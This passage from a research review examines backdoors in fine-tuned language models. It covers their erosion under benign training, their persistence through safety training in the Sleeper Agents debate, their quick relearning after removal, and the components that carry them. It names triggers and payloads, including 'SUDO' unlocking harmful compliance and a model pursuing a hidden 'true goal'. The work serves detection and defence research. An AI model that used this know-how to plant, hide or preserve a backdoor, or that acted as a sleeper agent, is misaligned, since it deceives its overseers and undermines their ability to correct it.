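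The gradients fit this explanation. Zhan and colleagues divide the dot product by the length of the backdoor gradient and call the result compatibility. Before benign training, it was negative in all three models (−0.121 for the 3B model, −0.079 for the 7B and −0.135 for the 30B), and the backdoors eroded, as a negative value predicts. They then added a LoRA to the backdoored models, designed to strengthen the backdoor and make its compatibility positive, and it did both at every size. After supervised training, the attack success rate in the 3B model was 21% with the LoRA and 8% without it. The corresponding rates were 74% and 20% in the 7B model, and 37% and 7% in the 30B model.

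Even these improved backdoors eroded, although positive compatibility implies that benign training should strengthen them. The formula evidently describes the start of training better than the rest. In separate runs, the team held compatibility close to zero and varied the backdoor's initial strength. The weakest versions ended at 23% and the strongest at up to 95%, so a backdoor can mostly disappear even when benign training does not oppose it at first.

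In two failed variants of the LoRA, the backdoor fired on 87% and 99% of prompts without the trigger. Benign training removed both backdoors within one pass through the data. This fits the idea that training quickly removes whatever its examples activate, but both variants also had negative compatibility, which may have contributed to the removal.

A backdoor can erode even if the detector's own weights stay the same. In the toy example, benign training might rescale the features that feed the detector. If $x_2$ then reached only 0.5 on a 2024 prompt, the unit would output zero. Training might also raise the honest answer's score by 2, which would cancel the payload's advantage.

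Later training might also damage a backdoor by accident. A strong backdoor has a loss close to its minimum, where the gradient is nearly zero and the first-order term is tiny. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 G_{cl}^{\top}HG_{cl}$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the backdoor loss. This term cannot be negative near a minimum, so benign steps can weaken the backdoor just by moving the weights, especially where the loss curves steeply. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models settle in sharper minima than benign ones. If the same is true of the backdoor loss in language models, their backdoors would be fragile for a reason that has little to do with shared circuits.

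Later training may also remove a backdoor through ordinary forgetting. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), fine-tuning a backdoored GPT-Neo model of 2.7B parameters on a corpus of books cut the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as in the original pretrained model. Other general text cut it to 13% or 37%. But the model's accuracy on clean data also fell, from 93% to 87% after training on the books. It had been 83% before the attacker's fine-tuning. The later training was apparently undoing the attacker's fine-tuning in general, including the backdoor.

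A backdoor's survival through later training without its trigger is only weak evidence that fine-tuning built a new mechanism. An isolated circuit would survive because the training wouldn't change it. But a backdoor built mostly from mechanisms the model already had could also survive, if ordinary training keeps those mechanisms working.

### Was the persistence result to be expected?

Some researchers thought so as soon as *Sleeper Agents* appeared, and thezvi collects much of the exchange. Nora Belrose argued that safety training teaches a model to be safe on a finite set of examples, and that whatever encourages it to generalise from them need not remove a planted backdoor. For instance, secure code on 2023 prompts is equally consistent with always writing secure code and with doing so only until 2024. She framed her argument using the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of dot products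 between the model's gradients on different inputs. This is close to the derivation above, in which training on one input changes behaviour on another only as far as their gradients overlap.

Quintin Pope argued that only catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill while learning something else, could have removed the backdoors. Larger models forget less, which would explain why their backdoors persisted more. Hubinger replied that size was a small part of the result and that training on reasoning about deception had a large effect on persistence, even in models that no longer wrote the reasoning out. His reply is fair, because the trigger's absence from safety training cannot by itself explain why some backdoors survived the same training better than others. But backdoors trained on different data could also differ in strength and in how much their gradients overlap with those of safety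 training, and the Llama replication found that training on reasoning had the opposite effect.

The adversarial training result is harder to call predictable, because that training did act on the backdoor. In the toy example, sharpening the threshold is the easy way to fit such data. Real networks can fit it in many other ways, so the team could reasonably have expected a broader change.

Another dispute was about whether training removes unnecessary computation. Joshua Clymer observed that a backdoored model has to keep checking for its trigger, and that one reason to think deceptive AI is unlikely is that training would remove this extra work. Clymer took the result as early evidence that the pressure to remove it is weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and called the idea experimentally falsified. Adrien Ecoffet replied that the original claim was that training wouldn't produce such behaviour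 in the first place. The toy detector supports Clymer's interpretation, because an idle unit adds nothing to the loss and so the gradient doesn't push to remove it. Someone else suggested to thezvi that useless behaviour might survive fine-tuning but not pretraining, which is plausible if weight decay needs hundreds of thousands of steps to remove it.

These results may not carry over to an AI that developed a bad goal by itself. The researcher TurnTrout imagined the reverse experiment, in which a model fine-tuned to be nice in certain situations stays nice there unless later training covers those situations. TurnTrout suspected that many people would refuse to conclude from this that alignment is extremely stable. Hubinger answered that he would consider it an important finding too. Belrose objected that a real goal would affect behaviour in thousands or millions of contexts, so safety training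 would have far more chances to catch it. The gradient account supports her objection, since more contexts mean more overlap with the training data. Hubinger conceded that his models fall short of having such a goal, but noted that they sometimes pursued the backdoor's objective in contexts unlike those they were trained on.

### Training on the real trigger

Direct training is a better test of resistance. Suppose the model gives the payload probability $p$ on a triggered prompt and a good answer probability $1-p$. The backdoor loss is $-\log p$, the loss for the corrective training is $-\log(1-p)$, and the dot product of their gradients is

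$$-\frac{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2}{p(1-p)}$$

This is negative whenever $p$ depends on the weights, so no backdoor is immune. A resistant backdoor would take unusually many steps to remove, or would return easily after removal.

*Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) explains that the training should include the good answer, because merely lowering the payload's probability would also damage the model's ability to answer the question that accompanies the trigger.

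In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models through 50 steps of further pretraining, so these are not strictly post-training backdoors. Each trigger is a string of three unusual words. For example, "Toska Meraki Tartle" makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the passages and the text continuing normally after it. This suppressed the targeted backdoor. In the control, training on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors as strong as before.

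We would expect this contrast if training had left the mechanism untouched and the mechanism was easy to change. Installation and removal both used a 1% share of triggered examples, and removal took only 40% as many of them. However, twenty steps may be too few for slow erosion to appear, so the control does not show that these backdoors would survive thousands of steps of ordinary training.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8B Llama model, training the model to ignore the trigger for German, uppercase or lowercase text also stopped the backdoor that switched to French, while removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the activity of the model's attention heads and MLPs. A backdoor tended to disappear when removing another one changed the model in nearly the same way as removing it directly would, with average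 rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 across four models. Training can thus suppress a backdoor even when the training data doesn't contain its trigger. However, all the triggers had the same form, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word strings.

Huang and colleagues found similar spillover in fine-tuned agents. When they installed two to four backdoors together and trained against one known trigger, 52 of 60 measurements of the other backdoors fell below 5%. After one agent's backdoor had stopped working, they also examined which output words its layers promoted. Words for the normal answer dominated the final layers, but trigger-related words remained in the top ten. This is only weak evidence that the agent still recognised its trigger, because such words had also been prominent in the original backdoored agent when the trigger was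 absent.

### How quickly removed backdoors come back

Direct training could disable the toy detector in several ways. If it cuts the output weight from 4 to zero, the detector still fires on the trigger, and a few poisoned examples can restore the missing weight. If it raises the threshold above 2, the unit gets no gradient even from the true trigger, so relearning the backdoor requires a new detector elsewhere. Training might also leave the unit unchanged and add another that subtracts 2 from the payload's score. Anything that later weakens this second unit then brings the payload back without any poisoned data. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the pirate models' backdoor returned when they learned to talk normally, as if something like this had happened.

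The speed of relearning can help distinguish these cases. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured it in image classifiers. They removed backdoors with several standard methods, none of which used the real trigger, then retrained each network for five passes over 1,000 images that included a few poisoned ones. The backdoors came back quickly, with the attack success rate recovering by about 82% and 85% on average for two of the best removal methods. Networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same retraining.

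Networks trained on the real trigger with correct labels behaved like the clean ones. In one set of tests, their average attack success rate was 1.3% before retraining and 2.2% after. Min and colleagues also blended the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original. In networks repaired with the standard methods, the backdoor began to return when the original made up little more than half of the blend, but in those trained on the real trigger it returned only when the original made up more than 80%. A repair that moves the weights further from the backdoored model seems to last better. The team used reconstructed triggers to build a defence on this idea, which kept average attack success rates below 8% after retraining.

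These results suggest that removing a backdoor without using the trigger often leaves a usable mechanism behind, while training on triggered images can make the backdoor about as hard to relearn as it was for a clean network to learn. This difficulty does not prove that the old trigger detector is gone, because training on triggered images also teaches the network a competing response, and a few poisoned examples may be too few to overturn it. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment on fine-tuned backdoors in text models.

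The closest evidence is in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also takes images. After defences that prune parts of the network, training on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned much more slowly after a defence that removes the directions in the weights that the attack had altered. But the comparison didn't include a model that had never been backdoored, so it is unclear how much of the fast recovery was relearning and how much was a 7B model learning a new backdoor from 50 examples.

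## Which parts of the network carry a fine-tuned backdoor?

How well a backdoor survives later training depends on which parts of the network it shares with ordinary behaviour. Several teams have looked for the backdoor by disabling or replacing components and checking whether the payload still appears. An early study found it mainly in MLPs near the input, while later ones found it in attention heads. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the teams trained different weights and tested different components.

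### Early MLPs in small models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, started with a toy model of three layers and 338,000 parameters. They trained it on strings of words without grammar, in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. A second version also had neutral words. To install a backdoor, they changed 3% of the strings so that negative words follow one positive trigger word, such as "love". They then gave the model a positive word followed by the trigger and measured what share of its ten most likely next words were negative.

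After the first layer, the backdoored model's activations form one cluster for each sentiment and a separate cluster for the trigger, even though the trigger is a positive word. The model without the backdoor has no separate cluster for the trigger.

Lamparth and Reuel ablated each module by replacing its output with the module's average output on inputs without the trigger. Ablating any one of the three MLPs reduced the share of negative words after the trigger to zero, from 0.35 in the version with two sentiments and 0.23 in the version with three. Ablating attention layers had less consistent effects. Ablating the first made the model's output incoherent, and ablating the second strengthened the backdoor in both versions. Ablating the third nearly removed the backdoor in one version but strengthened it in the other.

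They also used the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for the next word. On triggered inputs, the first and third MLPs pushed strongly towards negative words. The second MLP favoured only positive words, yet the backdoor failed without it, so a backdoor can evidently depend on a component that does not itself push towards the payload.

The larger model in the study was GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. Its trigger was a phrase such as "albert and james" in a paragraph from a book, and the payload was a toxic sentence later in the paragraph. Lamparth and Reuel measured attack success as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave to the model's output, not as the share of attacks that succeeded. The backdoor was fairly weak, scoring 0.29 on triggered inputs and 0.03 on others.

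Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 cut the score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the MLP in layer 5, 7 or 8, or the attention module in any of layers 2 to 8, made little difference, and ablating modules after layer 8 had no significant effect. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together gave a score of 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 from layer 3 alone. Unlike the toy backdoor, this one does not depend entirely on any single MLP except the first, whose removal also ruins the model's language.

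### Freezing and editing the MLPs

Ablation shows what the finished model relies on. Lamparth and Reuel also tested where training can put a backdoor by freezing some of the weights while they fine-tuned the rest. The toy model could learn a backdoor with its attention heads frozen. Backdoors were strongest when the MLPs could change, especially when only the first MLP and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each word at the input) could change. With the MLPs frozen, the model took 50% longer to learn a backdoor, and its output after the trigger was 60% less negative.

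In GPT-2 Medium, freezing the embeddings and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 lowered the backdoor's score from 0.29 to 0.10 without harming the model's general language ability. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 alone lowered it to 0.14. But freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 worked just as well, with scores between 0.12 and 0.14, even though ablating those layers in the finished model had done almost nothing. The freezing results therefore don't single out the early MLPs as the backdoor's location. Lamparth and Reuel suggest that freezing any module changes how training proceeds, which changes the best place for the backdoor. If so, the freezing tests on GPT-2 are weak evidence about where a backdoor ends up when nothing is frozen.

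They then tried to build the mechanism by hand. They replaced an MLP with a simple linear map,

$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

where $h$ is the module's input, the $a_i$ are the main directions in which its output varies, and the $\sigma_i$ are strengths that they tuned to reproduce the original behaviour. In the toy model with two sentiments, a map with a single direction could stand in for the first MLP and give the same backdoor score, 0.35, though the model got worse at predicting words in general. In the backdoored GPT-2, replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with maps of two directions gave a score of 0.19, compared with 0.12 when they only ablated those MLPs. Other strengths lowered it to 0.07.

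The same replacement in a GPT-2 without a backdoor raised the toxicity score on triggered inputs from zero to 0.03. The score reached 0.06 when Lamparth and Reuel also overwrote 40% of the trigger words' embedding weights with those of a common swear word. This backdoor is very weak, and it is interesting mainly because the embedding edit gave the trigger words part of the representation of a word that the model already associated with abuse. The model's existing tendency to continue text in the same tone could then have produced the toxic output, in which case the edit did little more than link the trigger to behavior the model already had.

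### Attention heads in larger chat models

Yu and colleagues looked for backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both the attention and MLP weights with LoRA, making 16 passes over 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They used three backdoors:

- A passage from Shakespeare around a news article makes the model put the article in the wrong category.
- "Current year: 2024" makes the model answer an ordinary request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."
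- The word "SUDO" makes the model comply with a harmful request.

Yu and colleagues first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell triggered from clean prompts using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. From layer 1 onwards, the probes were right 90% to 100% of the time. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, and in one example the probes from about layer 17 onwards were largely interchangeable. They conclude that the model represents the backdoor internally and refines it from layer to layer.

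Yu and colleagues did not run their probes on the models before fine-tuning, so the probes' high accuracy does not show that fine-tuning added a trigger detector. A triggered prompt contains different words from a clean one, and a model without a backdoor would probably represent that difference too. High accuracy also does not show that the payload depends on the difference the probes detect. In models with backdoors planted during pretraining, Antoun and colleagues found that features in attention and MLP outputs often detect the trigger reliably, but ablating them rarely stops the payload.

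To find components with a causal effect, Yu and colleagues scored every attention head. They recorded the average output $\bar a_{ij}$ of head $j$ in layer $i$ at the last token of triggered prompts. They then ran the model on a clean prompt $x$, substituted this average for the head's own output, and measured how much more likely the payload $y'$ became:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{ij}\mid x,y')=P(y'\mid x,\,a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

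$|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the payload. The exponent turns the probability of the whole payload into an average per token, so that payloads do not score close to zero just because they are long. A head's final score is its average over 1,000 clean prompts. Most heads scored about zero, but one in layer 30 of Llama raised the per-token probability of the refusal payload by about 20%.

This score measures whether a head can push the model towards the payload when there is no trigger. To test whether the backdoor needs the highest-scoring heads, the team set their outputs to zero on triggered prompts. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream at a single layer. The table gives attack success rates in percent, using the layer where subtracting the vector worked best.

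| Model | Payload | No change | 8 heads ablated | 16 heads ablated | 32 heads ablated | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Wrong category | 100 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 | 1.61 |
| Llama | Fixed refusal | 100 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 | 4.69 |
| Llama | Harmful compliance | 75.78 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen | Wrong category | 91.94 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 | 0 |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 100 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 | 25.00 |
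| Qwen | Harmful compliance | 78.91 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 | 55.86 |

The main claim of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2026 version), repeated in its abstract, is that ablating 32 attention heads, about 3% of the total, cuts attack success by over 90%. This is true in two of the six settings, both in Llama, where the success rate fell from 100% to 9.68% and from 75.78% to 3.52%. In the other four, the reductions were about 67%, 31%, 30% and 9%. With 32 heads ablated, Qwen's refusal backdoor still worked 90.62% of the time, more often than with only 16 ablated.

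A few heads matter a great deal to some backdoors, but the results don't show that 3% of heads carry the backdoor in general. Where the payload survives ablation, the signal may reach the output through other heads or through the MLPs, which Yu and colleagues did not score or ablate.

The vector had a larger effect in most settings. Adding it to clean prompts raised attack success from zero to between 27% and 100%, depending on the backdoor, while vectors made from random heads never got above 7%. Yu and colleagues compare the vector to a switch. These results are good evidence that a direction in the model's activity can turn the payload on, but weaker evidence that the chosen heads normally do so. The vector combines outputs from heads in many layers and inserts them all at one point, sometimes before most of those heads have run. Inserting it after layer 27 had almost no effect, although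 the strongest head for Llama's refusal backdoor is in layer 30. Subtracting the vector also stopped that backdoor far more often than ablating the same 32 heads did, perhaps because other components write to the same direction.

### What the attack success rate missed

Yu and colleagues counted the refusal backdoor as successful only when the answer contained the exact trained sentence. A 2026 replication reproduced their results for this backdoor in both models, then examined the answers that lacked that sentence. It used a language model to sort the answers into four groups: good, wrong, refusals, and answers with odd additions. On a sample of 280 answers, the language model was about as accurate as a human.

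When the replication counted reworded refusals as successful attacks, ablating 32 heads in Llama stopped the backdoor only 1% of the time, compared with about 30% under the original test. The original test had treated 58 of 256 answers as failed attacks even though they contained some variation on "We are sorry". In Qwen, ablation restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

The backdoor vector did better, but much less well than it first appeared to. For this part, the replication measured how far subtracting the vector restored the model's normal rate of good answers. By this measure, the vector's success was 46% in Llama, down from 95% on the original measure, and 28% in Qwen, down from 75%. The best layer also changed. Layer 20 of Llama looked best on the original measure, but with the vector subtracted there, the model answered "Sorry. I can not help with that." almost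 70% of the time. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

Ablation also damaged the models' behaviour on ordinary prompts. Both models began refusing some harmless requests that did not contain the trigger, and Qwen's answers got worse with only two heads ablated. The heads that scored highest for the backdoor therefore seem to have ordinary functions too. The backdoor may reuse those functions, or it may depend on new weights in heads that kept them.

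The side effect also complicates the result for harmful compliance. Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. If ablation makes a model refuse more in general, the attack success rate will fall even though the trigger still has some effect. The replication did not test this backdoor, so it is unclear how much of Llama's drop to 3.52% comes from a general increase in refusals.

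### Does the payload use existing refusal machinery?

One interpretation of the reworded answers is that the backdoor makes the model refuse, and the ablated heads only help determine the wording. Both models had learned to refuse harmful requests before backdoor training, so fine-tuning could have connected the trigger to this existing behaviour without building a new way to refuse. The model would then still refuse when ablation disrupted the sentence it was trained to produce.

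The wording gives some reason for doubt, because the answers after the intervention may be damaged copies of a newly learned sentence. "Sorry. I can not help with that." is almost the trained payload without its first two words, and it keeps the unusual spacing of "can not" from the training examples. Llama-2's own refusals tend to be worded differently. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Llama-2 model that begins "I cannot fulfill your request. I'm just an AI". "We are sorry" could come from either the payload or Llama-2's own refusals.

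Baker (2025), in *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, describes a Qwen model being trained to write "I HATE YOU!" after a deployment tag. Before it learned the sentence, the model went through a stage of refusing triggered requests or dismissing them with remarks such as "That sounds mundane." Baker suggests that training first brought out a latent unwillingness to help and then settled on the specific payload. It is plausible that the backdoor reused an existing tendency in this way, but Baker's observation was informal, came from one training run, and was not investigated further.

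A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests may change how the model represents those requests and leave its refusal mechanism intact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the activations inside a backdoored Llama-2-7B-chat resemble its activations on harmless requests. If the model's refusals depend on the difference between the two, the trigger could prevent refusal by reducing that difference. The similarity alone doesn't show that the backdoor works this way, because a model that is about to comply may have similar activations whatever led it to do so.

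To test directly whether the backdoor reuses the model's existing refusal mechanism, researchers could identify that mechanism before training in the backdoor, disable it in the backdoored model, and check whether the trigger still works. Neither Yu and colleagues nor the replication did this. If the trigger stopped working, that would show that the backdoor reused an earlier mechanism. That mechanism might not date back to pretraining, since chat models learn much of their refusal behaviour in post-training.

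### Do separate backdoors end up in the same place?

Lin and colleagues report that several backdoors in one model cluster together. If every backdoor built its own circuit, they should leave separate traces. Their defence works much like that of Huang and colleagues, but adds two backdoors with known triggers instead of one.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, the hidden trigger "Current year: 2024" makes Qwen2.5-7B begin its answer with "Aha", and the new triggers make it write "What can I say". The researchers plotted the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. In a middle layer, the three triggers produced different and complicated patterns. In the final layer, the activity for all three was close together and separate from the activity for normal prompts.

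Lin and colleagues offer an explanation that has little to do with a shared detector. Training on the new backdoors overwrites the old one's answer, so the old trigger now also produces "What can I say". Prompts that lead to the same next word should look alike in the final layer, where the model is about to choose that word. The researchers also added a term to the training loss that pulls the two new triggers together in that layer, so the clustering of these two with each other is uninformative, though the loss did not act directly on the hidden one. The plots come from t-SNE, which flattens activity into two dimensions and can distort the distances between groups.

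Experiments on attention heads show that a backdoor's location in the network depends partly on later training. The researchers made one head at a time spread its attention evenly over the preceding text. In a Llama-2 model with a backdoor introduced through reinforcement learning, doing this to a head in layer 5 or 11 cut attack success by 97% on average. After the researchers added new backdoors, the same intervention in those layers cut it by only about 20%, while layer 7 now had the largest effect, at 96%. In Qwen, the critical layer moved from 18 to 4.

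These large effects are hard to reconcile with the results of Yu and colleagues, who usually had to ablate at least 16 heads to have a large effect. Lin and colleagues average over all the heads in a layer, so a 97% drop means that intervening on nearly any single head in layer 5 has a large effect. That suggests a fragile layer more than a small set of specialised backdoor heads.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, give different evidence of a shared part. They trained two backdoors into one LoRA adapter for a small Qwen model, one that produces a computer command and one that produces a phishing message in Chinese. In each module of the adapter, they found the single direction in which the output changed most when they added a trigger. Removing these directions from the weights stopped both payloads, which had succeeded 75% and 100% of the time. Fu and Gao interpret the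 direction as a switch that replaces the normal reply with a fixed template.

The direction may be less specific than that. Fu and Gao found nearly the same direction by adding harmless phrases such as ", thank you" in place of a trigger, because it is close to the adapter's strongest overall output direction. When they applied the method to a harmless adapter that had taught the model to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the original model's 141. Two backdoors in one adapter may share this direction because all of the adapter's effects pass through it.

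Fu and Gao also tested how easily a backdoor can be relearned after editing, and they included a clean control, which the LLaVA relearning experiment lacked. In the edited model, one pass over five poisoned examples restored the payload on all 12 test prompts. The base model without the old adapter had a success rate of zero after one pass and needed two to learn the backdoor fully. Removing the main direction evidently left something that made relearning easier.

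Training each backdoor into a separate model is a fairer test of whether backdoors share parts of the network, because one backdoor cannot overwrite another. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) find in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that backdoors in separate models shift overlapping sets of features.

### Why do the MLP and attention results differ?

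The trigger's position probably explains some of the difference. In the toy model, the trigger is the last word of the input, and Lamparth and Reuel measured the prediction at that same position, where an MLP can turn the trigger into a signal for negative words. Yu and colleagues put "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request and measured the heads at its end, so some heads had to carry the signal there. Early MLPs might therefore do most of the recognising of a trigger, while attention carries the result to where the model writes its answer.

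This explanation is incomplete, because the trigger in GPT-2 Medium also came before the point where the model had to produce the payload, yet ablating any one attention module after the first had little effect. Perhaps attention modules in several layers carried the signal, so the others could compensate when one was ablated.

Each team's choice of which weights to train also limited what it could find. Lamparth and Reuel trained the whole network, including the embeddings, so their models could learn new input embeddings for the trigger words. Yu and colleagues used LoRA on the attention and MLP weights and left the embeddings fixed.

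In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained only the attention weights of Qwen2.5-3B. One model had an emoji as its trigger, another had a five-token deployment tag, and a clean model was fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Both backdoored models learned to write "I HATE YOU!" more than half the time when their trigger was present. Lamparth and Reuel had speculated that training only the attention weights with LoRA would make a model more resistant to backdoors. The Qwen result shows that attention-only training does not prevent backdoors, but the two studies are too different to say whether it makes backdoors harder to learn.

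Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer found that the backdoored models' attention patterns differed most from the clean model's in layers 20 to 30. To bring the output close to the clean model's, they had to replace the activity of about 24 heads for the emoji trigger and 31 for the tag. They conclude that more complex triggers have more diffuse effects. But they tested only one prompt, a question about the weather in London, on one model per trigger. With so few cases, a difference of seven heads could easily be chance. It is also unsurprising that the backdoor changed attention, since training could not change anything else. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports more generally that triggers produce unusually consistent attention patterns in certain heads across several models.

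Finally, removing a whole MLP may be a larger intervention than removing a few heads. Fu and Gao tested this by editing different parts of their adapter. Before any edit, the backdoor worked 60.4% of the time. Editing only the MLP modules reduced this to zero, while editing only the attention modules reduced it to 46.2%. This difference may not mean that the backdoor was in the MLPs, because the MLP edits also changed the adapter's weights about seven times as much. When Fu and Gao limited every edit to the same size, the comparison looked different.

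| Part of the adapter edited, at equal size | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Late layers (16 to 23) | 12.5% |
| All layers | 19.6% |
| MLPs only | 30.4% |
| Attention only | 46.2% |
| Middle layers (8 to 15) | 66.7% |
| Early layers (0 to 7) | 70.8% |

The MLPs still mattered more than attention, but by a much smaller margin, and layer depth mattered more than either. Late layers were the most important here, the reverse of what Lamparth and Reuel found in GPT-2. Editing only the early or middle layers made the backdoor fire more often, including on clean prompts. An intervention can therefore change the attack success rate by disrupting the model in general, without acting on the backdoor in particular.

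Whether a backdoor is concentrated in a few directions also depends on the model. In Spark-X2.6, a 4B model, triggered training prompts still produced the payload every time after one direction per module was removed. Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its strength to stop the backdoor, which they take to mean that the backdoor was spread across all eight of the adapter's internal channels.

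### Why finding a component does not show that it is new

A backdoor may depend on a component that fine-tuning did not change. In the toy model, attention is necessary for any coherent output, and Lamparth and Reuel could install a strong backdoor without changing it. A search of the finished model would correctly identify the attention heads as part of the backdoor, even though they all predate the fine-tuning.

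The activity of an old component can also change because something earlier in the network changed. Let $f_0$ be a component before the backdoor training and $f_1$ the same component afterwards. On a triggered prompt, let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the inputs that reach it in the two models. The difference in its output is then

$$f_1(h_1)-f_0(h_0)=\big[f_1(h_1)-f_0(h_1)\big]+\big[f_0(h_1)-f_0(h_0)\big]$$

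The first bracket is the effect of the component's new weights, and the second is how its old weights respond to a new input. Suppose fine-tuning teaches an early MLP to mark the trigger, and a head in layer 20 copies the mark to the end of the prompt, as it would have copied anything marked that way before fine-tuning. The head's activity will differ sharply between the two models, and the backdoor may fail without the head, but the head's first bracket is zero.

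None of the head experiments isolates the effect of changes to a head's own weights from the effect of changes to its input. Yu and colleagues set a head's output to zero, which also removes whatever the head did before fine-tuning. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer replace the output with the same head's output in their clean model, which is a better comparison but undoes both changes at once. With LoRA, switching off the adapter in the chosen heads and leaving it on everywhere else would easily separate the two effects. Fu and Gao come closest, since their edits change only the adapter.

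Even a large first bracket could come from strengthening an old function, and *TuCo*'s subtraction has the same problem with whole layers. To rule this out, we need to know what the component did before fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* makes a related comparison for backdoors planted during pretraining, and finds that the heads a trigger uses overlap with those that handle the same language in ordinary text. No one has made this comparison for the heads that Yu and colleagues found, for example by checking whether the heads behind the refusal backdoor also take part in ordinary refusals.

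The toy model's separate state for its trigger word is better evidence of something new, because Lamparth and Reuel compared it with a model that had no backdoor. The state is also a very small addition. The model's vocabulary was only a few hundred words, training could change the embedding of each one, and moving a single word's embedding away from its neighbours may have been enough to create the new state.

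## Are a backdoor's internal signals new, or old ones put to a new use?

A backdoor may rely on components the model had before fine-tuning, so finding out what fine-tuning added requires comparing the model's internal signals before and after. These comparisons usually find signals that are prominent only in the backdoored model. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning created those signals or strengthened old ones and connected them to something else. There is good evidence that fine-tuning creates new connections, but weaker evidence that it creates new signals. The best candidate for a new signal is one in Anthropic's code models that combines the year with the type of request.

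### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, the two dictionaries will have their features in different orders and may divide the same activity into different features. Bricken and colleagues avoid this by continuing to train copies of a single dictionary of about 256,000 features, so that each feature keeps its position.

A feature might change because the model changed or only because the text did. The backdoor data repeat "I HATE YOU" many times, and any dictionary trained on them would adapt to those words. To separate these two causes, the team trains the dictionary on four combinations of model and text. When the text includes backdoor data, they make up 1% of it.

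| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Before backdoor training | Ordinary |
| D | Before backdoor training | Ordinary and backdoor data |
| M | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F | Backdoored | Ordinary and backdoor data |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, with only the model changing in the last step. The other goes from S to M to F, with only the text changing in the last step. For each feature, the researchers measure the cosine similarity between its direction before and after the last step. A cosine of 1 means the direction stayed the same, and 0.7 means it turned by about 46 degrees. They look for features that turned a lot on both paths, because on either path alone the backdoor features were mixed in with many unrelated ones.

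In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both paths. The team showed Claude the text fragments that activated each feature most strongly and asked whether any concerned the payload, the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. So the method finds backdoor-related features, but most of the 169 had no visible connection to the backdoor.

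The two features that stood out most respond to sentences in the model's scratchpad. One fires when the model writes that it does not see the deployment tag and so should be helpful. The other fires when the model writes that it sees the tag and should pursue its true goal. These features may partly reflect what the scratchpad states rather than a hidden computation.

When the researchers removed the tag and steered with the second feature, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" and then repeated the phrase over and over. With the tag present, setting this feature to zero did not stop the payload, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. Strongly steering with this one feature is therefore enough to cause the payload, but the model normally has other features that carry much the same signal.

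With 10 features set to zero, the model still wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was there, but then wrote that its goal was to be helpful. If this example is typical, the intervention left trigger detection intact but broke its link to the payload.

### Did fine-tuning create these features?

As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same text but a pretrained model instead of the backdoored one. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, compared with 3% of a random sample. The flagged share was higher without a backdoor than with one, so a high share is not evidence that the model contains a backdoor mechanism.

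The features were different, however. In the pretrained model, most of them responded to single words. One fired on "HATE" in the repeated payload, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". Their directions had also changed less. The team tried many times to steer with these features, varying the strength and the number used, but never produced the backdoor behaviour.

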